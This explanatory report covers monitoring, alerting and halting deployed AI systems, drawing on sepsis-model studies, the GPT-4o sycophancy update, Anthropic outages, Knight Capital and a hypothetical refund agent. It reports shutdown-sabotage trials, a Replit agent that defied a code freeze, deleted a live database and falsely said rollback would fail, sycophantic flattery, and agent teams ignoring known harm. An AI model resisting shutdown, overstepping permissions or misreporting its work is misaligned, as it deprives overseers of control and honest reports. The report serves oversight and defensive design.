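Random checks are simpler where someone can judge a case soon after the decision. For AI that reports on X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of those the AI has called normal. At the retailer, one employee who needs five minutes per case could check 48 random refund decisions in a four-hour shift. If three or more wrong payments trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in a normal shift is about 1%, while the chance of catching the 10% fault in a shift is 87%. Checking this way would usually detect the fault in four hours instead of the eight in the earlier example, and it does not depend on customers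 complaining.

### What hospitals learned about the Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers had properly tested it. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, from December 2018 to October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared these scores with later evidence of sepsis, which occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

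Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model achieved 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

At the alert level tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but only about 12% of these involved sepsis. It added little to what doctors already knew, because it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

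Part of the disagreement with Epic was about when sepsis begins. Epic's developers had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by flagging patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis, which is of little use as an early warning.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. When the researchers set each site's alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The required level ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of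 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

These results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. The study excluded sepsis that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of cases. The definition of sepsis also depended partly on doctors ordering tests and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders, which would make the prediction seem correct. This bias is the reverse of the one Ansari and colleagues describe.

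In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changes its definition could therefore see accuracy rise or fall without any change to the model.

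The way researchers count predictions matters even more. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the version without local adjustment. The AUC was 0.86 when they took only each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they repeatedly tested whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The lower figure is closer to what nurses experience, because they respond to alerts one at a time.

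With so much variation, each hospital needs to check the model on its own patients. But in 2024, only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it, and most of those had no continuous check for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

### False alarms and alert fatigue

Most alerts can be false even when a monitor is good, because faults are rare. Suppose 1% of hours are faulty, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of normal hours. In 10,000 hours, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 faulty hours and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only about 15% of its alerts (90 of 585) are correct. A fault is still about 15 times more likely during an alert than in an average hour, which is a good reason to check the system but not necessarily to halt it.

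If the retailer used this monitor around the clock, its on-call staff would get about ten alerts a week, eight or nine of them false. People who receive many false alerts may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. The sepsis studies counted alerts but did not measure how often staff ignored them, so they don't show how much fatigue the alerts caused. But Tuttle and colleagues judged that 24 false alerts for each true one would probably be unsustainable in routine care.

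Combining signals can help, depending on how the retailer combines them. The table assumes two monitors, each as good as the one above.

| Rule for raising an alert | Faulty hours caught (of 100) | False alarms (in 9,900 normal hours) | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Either of two independent monitors | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Both of two independent monitors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
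| Both, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 248 | 25% |

Adding a second monitor makes the alerts less reliable if either monitor can raise an alarm alone. Requiring both to agree works much better, but mainly if they make different mistakes. A holiday rush could disturb both the mix of requests and the number of approvals, so the retailer might do better to combine monitoring one of these with random checks by staff.

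A persistence rule raises an alarm only if the signal lasts, for example for two hours in a row. If false alarms occur independently, this would reduce them from about one in 20 hours to one in 400. Detection would take an extra hour, which may be acceptable for refunds but not for automated trading. The retailer could also let a very large change, such as a doubling of approvals, bypass the rule.

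Muting repeated alerts is riskier. Many hospitals silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts had silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis. A safer approach is to send weaker signals to a list that someone reviews each day and interrupt people only for stronger ones. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that some sepsis alerts could place a patient on a watch list.

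Finally, each alert needs a named recipient. If it goes to a shared mailbox, everyone who sees it may assume that someone else is dealing with it. The retailer can send it to one on-call engineer, then to a second if the first has not acknowledged it within, say, 15 minutes. It should also record how long people take to respond and how many alerts prove to be real. If responses slow down while most alerts are still false, the retailer should fix the monitor before blaming the staff.

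## Detecting failure in language models and agents

Much of what a language model writes can't be checked against a later outcome, the way a hospital eventually finds out whether a patient had sepsis or the retailer finds out whether it should have paid a refund. If a customer asks the refund agent why a parcel is late, many different replies would be acceptable, and many others would be wrong in different ways, such as inventing a delivery date or being accurate but rude. The retailer has no single correct answer to compare the replies with, so it can't score them by counting matches. An agent is even harder to judge because it may take dozens of steps and recover from some of its mistakes.

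*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what people who build, run and study AI find difficult about monitoring it. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Participants said they lacked both agreed monitoring standards and correct answers to check outputs against. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". How people interact with AI came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which suggests that research has neglected the subject. The report collected opinions and did not test any methods, so it is better evidence of what operators lack than of what works.

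In practice, operators combine several partial methods.

### Test prompts

An operator can write a fixed set of prompts with easily checked answers and send them to the live system every hour. Because the prompts stay the same, a falling score points to a change in the system rather than in the customers. The retailer might use 200 invented refund requests, with the payment step disabled. Running them hourly would add a third to the agent's 600 requests and roughly a third to the model bill.

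The method detects only failures that the prompts cover. If a bug makes the agent ignore the return deadline, prompts about late returns will expose it within the hour, but a set without them will not reveal it. Staff also have to update the expected answers whenever the refund policy changes.

Detecting a small decline in quality takes many prompts. By the formula for canary releases, engineers would need about 2,900 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77%. They need fewer if they give both versions the same prompts and look only at those where the results differ. If the old version passes and the new one fails on 6% of all prompts, and the reverse happens on 3%, about 780 prompts are enough.

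### Graded samples and model graders

People who read real conversations can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, but reading is slow. At five minutes each, one employee could read 96 conversations in an eight-hour day, out of the refund agent's 14,400. A problem that affects one conversation in a thousand would appear in that sample about once every ten days, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Reading customers' conversations also intrudes on their privacy.

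A second language model can grade every conversation, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". It costs much less than a person but makes mistakes of its own. Suppose the grader flags 90% of the refund agent's wrong decisions and, by mistake, 5% of its correct ones. In a normal hour it would flag about 35 of the 600 requests, although only six are wrong. During the fault, when 60 are wrong, it would flag about 81. The number of flags therefore rises by a factor of 2.3 while the number of errors rises tenfold. If the retailer knows how often the grader is wrong, it can correct for this:

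**estimated error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

During the fault, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%, which is correct. The jump from 35 flags to 81 is also far too large to be chance, so a grader can expose the fault within an hour even if most of its individual flags are wrong.

However, the correction fails if the grader changes. If an update raises the grader's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the formula will give an error rate of 6.8% for an agent that is working normally. The retailer therefore needs some cases that people have graded, and should test the grader on them whenever either model changes. The grader and the agent may also share a weakness. If both are built on the same model, a forged receipt that deceives one may well deceive the other, and the grader's catch rate for that kind of fraud could be close to zero.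 Rao and colleagues list how to divide the work between human and model graders among the unsettled questions.

### Complaints

Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but the people who complain are not typical users. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that most people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them.

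A user's complaint is much more useful if engineers can connect it to a technical record. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users had been reporting for weeks that Codex was getting worse, but neither the main product statistics nor the team's own use of it immediately showed a decline. The team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware it ran on, and was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

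The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and quality fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A group of engineers worked on nothing else for a full week to establish this, and few deployers could spare engineers for that long. A retailer can still attach the model version, prompt version and list of tool calls to each complaint.

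### Tool calls, limits and final states

An agent's actions are easier to measure than the quality of its prose. In 2026, Stella Laurenzo examined 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. InfoQ (2026) reported that the agent had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first. Anthropic's investigation found similar symptoms but did not confirm everything in the audit. Laurenzo worked from session records, so outsiders may be able to detect a change in a model's behaviour without inspecting the model.

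The retailer could count how often the refund agent looks up the delivery record before paying. If the share falls from 98% to 80%, the retailer knows something has changed without having to judge any refunds. The count is easy once the logs are in one place, but Rao and colleagues found that operators often struggle with logs scattered across several systems. Models can also behave in ways that their monitors miss. This count, for example, would miss an agent that looks up every record but misreads it.

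Limits on spending and permissions restrict the damage an agent can do, and they can also trigger a warning when it tries to exceed them. Suppose the retailer caps total refunds at $30,000 an hour. The agent normally approves 480 refunds an hour averaging $50, or $24,000. If it started paying everyone twice, it would reach the cap in under 40 minutes. But the fault in the main example adds only 54 payments, which brings the total to $26,700, still below the cap. A cap of $25,000 would catch the fault, but it would also delay honest customers' refunds whenever the shop was busy.

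The retailer can also check the result of the agent's work rather than how it worked. Each night, it might compare the payment ledger with the warehouse's records to find refunds without a returned parcel or returned parcels without a refund. This is more reliable than the agent's own account of its work, which was a weak point of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Such a check could catch a fault that occurred in Codex. When an edit to a file failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and created it again, according to Tibo. Each step was reasonable, but if something interrupted the agent after the deletion, the file would be gone.

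These checks require someone to define the correct result and connect the systems that record it. They can be slow, since a returned parcel may take a week to arrive. They also miss harm that doesn't show up in the records, such as telling a customer someone else's address.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

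The model generally did well in automated tests, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and engineers compare the results with the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable test results, and it decided to release the model.

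Those numbers were not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward. A model trained on user approval will tend to score well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user. OpenAI believes that the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

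The release finished on Friday, and staff monitored early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Detection took about three days from the start of the release, and complete withdrawal took about two more. The rollback alone took 48 times as long as the half hour assumed for halting the refund agent.

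The testers' unease was a reason for OpenAI to look further, for example by having people grade a sample of conversations in which users asked for personal advice. But the testers had not named the problem, and a company that delayed every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good. Its refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following year is consistent with that promise.

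### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

The GPT-4o update was a single release that changed the model for everyone. Anthropic had a harder problem in August 2025, when three faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models overlapped. None was a deliberate change to a model. In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code again made answers worse. The table combines the dates from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

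| What went wrong | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A software fault sometimes excluded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9–18 |
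| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to be brief made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their next messages were then likely to go there too, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

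An invented example shows why tests could miss the early stage. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passes 80% of test prompts but only 40% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall pass rate falls by 0.32 percentage points, and engineers would need about 250,000 prompts each before and after the fault to detect the difference reliably. If 16% are affected, the rate falls by 6.4 points, and they would need about 680 each. Even these estimates assume that test prompts are routed the same way as customers' requests.

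Anthropic also cited its noisy tests and said that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answers could still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults hard to reproduce. The software fault also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

In early August, user reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Each fault caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day. A timeline of every change, however minor, might have helped them make the connection.

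Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, and on 17 September it declared the incident resolved (*Model output quality*, 2025). The routing fix was then still being rolled out to Amazon Bedrock, a service through which other companies rent the models. The fault had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock, but a deployer there could not have assumed that Anthropic's announcement applied to its own service.

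Anthropic had planned more sensitive tests and continuous testing of its live systems, yet in 2026 users again noticed problems first. According to Anthropic, neither its tests nor its staff's own use of Claude Code initially reproduced them. One problem, lost reasoning, occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Another, an instruction to be brief, had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt one at a time. They then reversed the change immediately.

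These faults were in the product built around the model, whereas the 2025 faults were in the systems running the model itself. This time Anthropic could immediately confirm that those systems were working normally, so its monitoring of them may have improved. Its plans after the second incident included having more staff use exactly the same version as customers and releasing risky changes gradually.

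All these accounts come from the companies themselves, and they describe failures that users noticed. Failures that nobody complained about would not have led to a postmortem, so the accounts probably overstate how well complaints detect failures. A retailer that rents a model should therefore run its own test prompts rather than wait for the developer to announce a problem.

### Teams of agents

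Some companies now divide work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in such teams often do not catch one another's mistakes. The study compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model, on two programming tasks. It used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement. An Anthropic fellowship programme supported the work.

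In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In another task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views while recommending very little misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement improved on an ordinary team's score, which is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the second.

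| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead, one of the eight programmers, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file, including other agents' work. In the sepsis task, adding a lead brought the average team up to the level of a single agent, although it did not help every model. In the news task, a lead alone made no clear difference, and teams also needed the written specification to close most of the gap.

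The researchers also used a model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they studied, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, at least one agent noticed harm in an average of 27% of ordinary team runs on the sepsis task and 7% on the news task. These figures may be too low, because the grading model had to support each finding with a quotation and record nothing when the evidence was ambiguous.

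Less testing explains only part of the gap between teams and single agents. In the sepsis task, the gap falls from 24.1 points to 18.4 after adjusting for whether anyone tested the program, to 16.8 after also adjusting for whether anyone noticed harm, and to 3.9 after adding attempts to fix it. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from agents that saw a problem and did not try to fix it, often because it was outside their assigned part. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. They did not control these behaviours experimentally, so the figures do not prove cause and effect. In the news task, the same adjustments explain only 16% of the gap.

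A single agent's results were also a poor guide to how a team would behave. With Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 points below single agents in the sepsis task but only 3 points below in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. In ten other tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, and the gap was larger than for most other models. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' score above the single agent's. The study covers only Claude models, and none of its tasks involved running a live service.

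If the retailer split the refund agent into one agent that reads requests, another that checks the policy and a third that pays, each could do its own part correctly and the team could still pay the wrong people. The retailer should test the whole process from request to payment, and give one agent or employee both the job of checking the final result and the authority to correct any step in the process.

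## How a running system is stopped

An operator who finds a fault usually has several ways to stop the system, from switching off one tool to cutting the power to a building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes these options by level, owner and action. The level is the part of the system where someone intervenes, such as the software, the network or the hardware. The owner is whoever has technical control there, which may not be the company that built the AI. The action is what the owner does, and it can be narrow or broad at any level; a network operator, for example, can block one address or disconnect many.

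### From one tool to the power supply

The table applies this scheme to the refund agent. The times are rough estimates for staff who have access and know the procedure, and they leave out the time needed to find someone authorized to order a halt.

| Action | Usual owner | Time to act | What else it disrupts | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one tool | On-call engineer | Seconds to minutes | Work that needs the tool | A test refund fails |
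| Limit rate or spending | On-call engineer | Seconds to minutes | Customers wait longer | Payments stay below the limit |
| Require human approval | Customer service manager | Minutes to hours | Staff leave other work | Every new payment has a named approver |
| Revoke credentials | Security staff or payment provider | Seconds to an hour | Other software using the same key | The old key fails from every server |
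| Roll back | Engineers | Minutes to a day | Other improvements in the new version | Every server reports the old version, and sampled decisions are right |
| Close the interface | Web team | Seconds to minutes | All customers using the agent | New requests no longer reach it |
| Isolate the network | Network staff or cloud provider | Minutes | Everything else on those servers | Outgoing connections fail |
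| Cut the power | Data centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other users of the equipment | The servers are off, and no copy runs elsewhere |

Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident. For the refund agent, this is probably disabling its payment tool, which would still let it tell customers where their parcels are. If it was also giving out other people's addresses, the retailer would have to close the whole interface. A narrow halt relies on a correct diagnosis, so a broader one is safer when nobody knows what is wrong.

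Some of these actions only reduce the harm. Slowing the agent from 600 requests an hour to 60 would cut the extra loss from $2,700 an hour to $270, but 540 customers an hour would join a backlog. If staff had to approve every request at five minutes each, the retailer would need 50 people. Checking only refunds of more than $75, about a fifth of requests, would take ten people, but wrong payments of $75 or less would continue.

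Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. Revoking them stops payments regardless of what the model writes, but some services continue to accept a revoked key until it expires. The retailer should also give the agent its own key, because revoking a shared one might stop the ordinary checkout too.

Broader halts can make the investigation harder. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs that engineers need and doesn't undo messages and payments already sent. A retailer that rents cloud servers also can't physically disconnect them.

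A dashboard that reads "off" may show only that someone sent the shutdown command. Perez points out that if an agent loses one tool, its program may retry, use a substitute or find another route. The retailer should therefore check the payment ledger, where the harm occurs. The agent normally makes about eight payments a minute, so five minutes without a payment is good evidence that it has stopped, unless the provider sends payments in hourly batches.

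### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A badly chosen halt can make an incident worse, as happened at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses exceeded $10 million a minute. Its software was conventional automation, but an AI operator could easily make the same mistakes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings.

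In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

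Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and it lost over $460 million on them.

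Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so an automatic stop at $2 million would probably have triggered within seconds.

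Knight also had no procedures for major incidents. Its technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The fault was on the eighth server, which had not received that code, although the latest release was a reasonable thing to suspect. The rollback restored Power Peg on the other seven, and they began sending repeated orders too.

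Disconnecting all eight servers from the market would have stopped the orders before anyone knew the cause. The servers handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting them would have been costly, but almost certainly less costly than letting them run. Engineers who are unsure of a fault's cause should usually stop the harmful activity first, then try a rollback on a copy that cannot affect customers.

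### Automatic cut-outs

An automatic cut-out stops a system when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person. Chemical plants use sensors and valves this way to bring a process to a safe condition. An AI agent's cut-out can be built into its harness, the program that turns the model's replies into actions. Joshi's harness, Crewroom, ends a task after about 100 steps, which stops an agent from repeating itself indefinitely (Joshi, 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*).

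Cut-outs are most useful when harm accumulates faster than people can respond. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed how a typical AI company might control its own coding agents. They concluded that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid halt ineffective, and questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with the agents. They worked from public documents about a generic company, so they identified a plausible weakness but did not measure how often it matters.

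The retailer could add a cut-out that automatically stops payments once the refund agent's approvals reach a certain number in an hour. The fault raises hourly approvals from 480 to 534. The table shows what would happen with the cut-out in place.

| Threshold | Chance of catching the fault in its first hour | False halts from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 500 approvals | Over 99% | Three or four a week |
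| 520 approvals | About 97% | Less than one in five years |

The higher threshold looks much better. If it caught the fault in the first hour, the extra loss would be at most about $2,700 instead of $28,350, because the cut-out would remove the two-hour decision as well as most of the detection time. However, this assumes a steady 600 requests an hour. On a busy day with 660 requests, a healthy agent would approve about 528 and trip the cut-out, so the retailer should set the threshold as a share of requests. A defective batch of products could still trip it by raising the share of valid claims. As a compromise, the cut-out could hold payments until staff have looked at a sample, which would delay customers' money but not lose their requests.

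### Keep-alive signals

Most cut-outs need something to send a stop signal. In a keep-alive design, the system instead runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Many chemical plants work this way, so a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state. Hall reports a similar proposal for AI chips from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley (*What even is an AI kill switch?*, Scientific American, September 2026). Each chip would stop working unless it received a message every minute.

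The retailer could do the same on a small scale by giving the refund agent a payment key that lasts five minutes and having a separate monitor renew it. If the monitor crashed or staff withheld renewal, payments would stop within five minutes, and the fault would cost at most $225 extra in that time. But a crashed monitor would also stop a healthy agent, perhaps in the middle of the night.

The value of a keep-alive signal depends on what the monitor checks before renewing the key. If the monitor renews it without checking the agent's payments, the signal shows only that the monitor is running. Perez makes a similar point about chips that need regular authorisation. Such a scheme would depend on who decides whether to renew the authorisation, and on what evidence.

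### Keeping the halt independent of the agent

An operator should not rely on the agent to stop itself. Perez describes more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, which ranks above a user's message. These scenarios were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark with more realistic ones. Neither figure measures how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use, but both are high enough that an instruction should not be the only way to stop one.

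A model's output becomes an action only when a program carries it out. Perez argues that people can halt the system at this point because the program is conventional software. If the refund agent writes "pay $50" after the retailer has revoked its key, the payment fails. The halt works only if the agent can't issue itself a new key, restart its own server or change the monitor. The stop control also needs separate equipment, because a stop button on the agent's own server may be unreachable when that server is overloaded.

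Agents can also obey too readily. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's, then persuaded an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. The halt mechanism therefore has to verify who is giving the command. It also needs protection from attack. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the emergency shutdown controllers. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

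### Halting the refund agent with payments in progress

Suppose the payment provider holds each refund for half an hour before sending it. When the on-call engineer halts the faulty agent, about 267 payments are waiting, worth roughly $13,350, and about 30 of them are wrong. Switching off the agent's server would not stop any of these payments, so the engineer should freeze the queue first. The engineer should not delete the queue, because most of the customers are owed their refunds.

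The retailer may run several copies of the agent to share the work, and its cloud software may automatically replace any copy that stops. The engineer should therefore set the permitted number of copies to zero rather than close them one by one. If the engineer missed one of eight copies, that copy would still handle 75 requests an hour and cost the retailer almost $340 extra.

The agent may also have delegated work to helper agents, which can continue after it stops. If their keys depend on the main agent's key, revoking that key disables all of theirs. The halt should also cancel every open approval request, because an employee who clicks "allow" ten minutes later could release another payment.

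Stopping all this reliably is difficult even for someone who has thought carefully about it. Joshi's tests supported Crewroom's central rule that no new tool call or model request should begin after a stop. But when Joshi checked the harness against a list of 30 requirements, it failed 14, including the broader requirement on stopping. This was one person's assessment of their own software, so it doesn't show how other harnesses would perform.

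A half-finished transaction is harder to deal with than one that has not started. The payment provider may have refunded a customer just before the agent stopped, so that the agent had no time to record the payment. After a restart, the agent could treat the refund as unpaid and pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, identifies such duplicates as a common restart failure. To prevent them, the agent can log each payment before making it and attach a unique number, which the provider uses to reject repeats. Staff can then compare the log with the provider's records and settle any refund whose status is unclear.

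Software engineers use a method called a saga to handle partly completed work. It divides a long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating operation that can undo its effects (*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). For example, if an agent has approved a refund and cancelled the order, software can reinstate the order. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a research system that prepares these operations when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order after a failure.

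Compensation has limits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that nobody can unsend an e-mail, and that undoing one agent's work is harder when other agents have acted at the same time. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works on such agents and found that only 27 had any mechanism for rollback.

Another approach is to delay actions that cannot be undone. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and Liu (2026) present a system that holds an agent's irreversible actions until it has checked the whole task. They report fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays. The retailer could simply hold every refund for 24 hours. All the wrong payments from the ten-and-a-half-hour fault would then still be in the queue when the engineer froze it, and the retailer could recover the whole $28,350. Staff would still have to find the wrong payments, and every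 honest customer would wait an extra day for a refund.

### The agent's safe state

The refund agent is in a safe state when all of the following are true:

- No copy or helper can make a payment.
- Every queued payment is on hold.
- Staff have a list of the half-finished refunds.
- The logs are intact.
- Customers know that their requests are waiting for someone else.

The engineer should stop payments at once but can let conversations end more gradually, with a message explaining the delay. Industrial machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop.

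A safe state depends on what the system does. Cutting power to a chemical plant without following the correct sequence can release the substances operators want to contain. If a hospital halts a sepsis model, nurses may take the lack of alerts as good news, so the screen has to show that the model is off. Knight's orders stopped after 45 minutes, but the firm still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions, so it was not yet in a safe state. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term.

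### Replit and the damage that remains

Stopping a system prevents further harm but doesn't repair the harm already done. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change.

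The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, says the agent had direct access to the live database and ignored repeated orders, including eleven warnings in capital letters. Stopping the agent after the deletion would not have restored any records. Removing its permission to delete live data would have enforced the freeze whatever the agent did.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack reported that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. An operator should consult the backups and the documentation, not the agent that caused the damage. The agent also said it had "panicked", but its false claim about the rollback makes this weak evidence of why it acted.

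Replit's chief executive announced three measures that would have helped more than a faster stop button: automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes.

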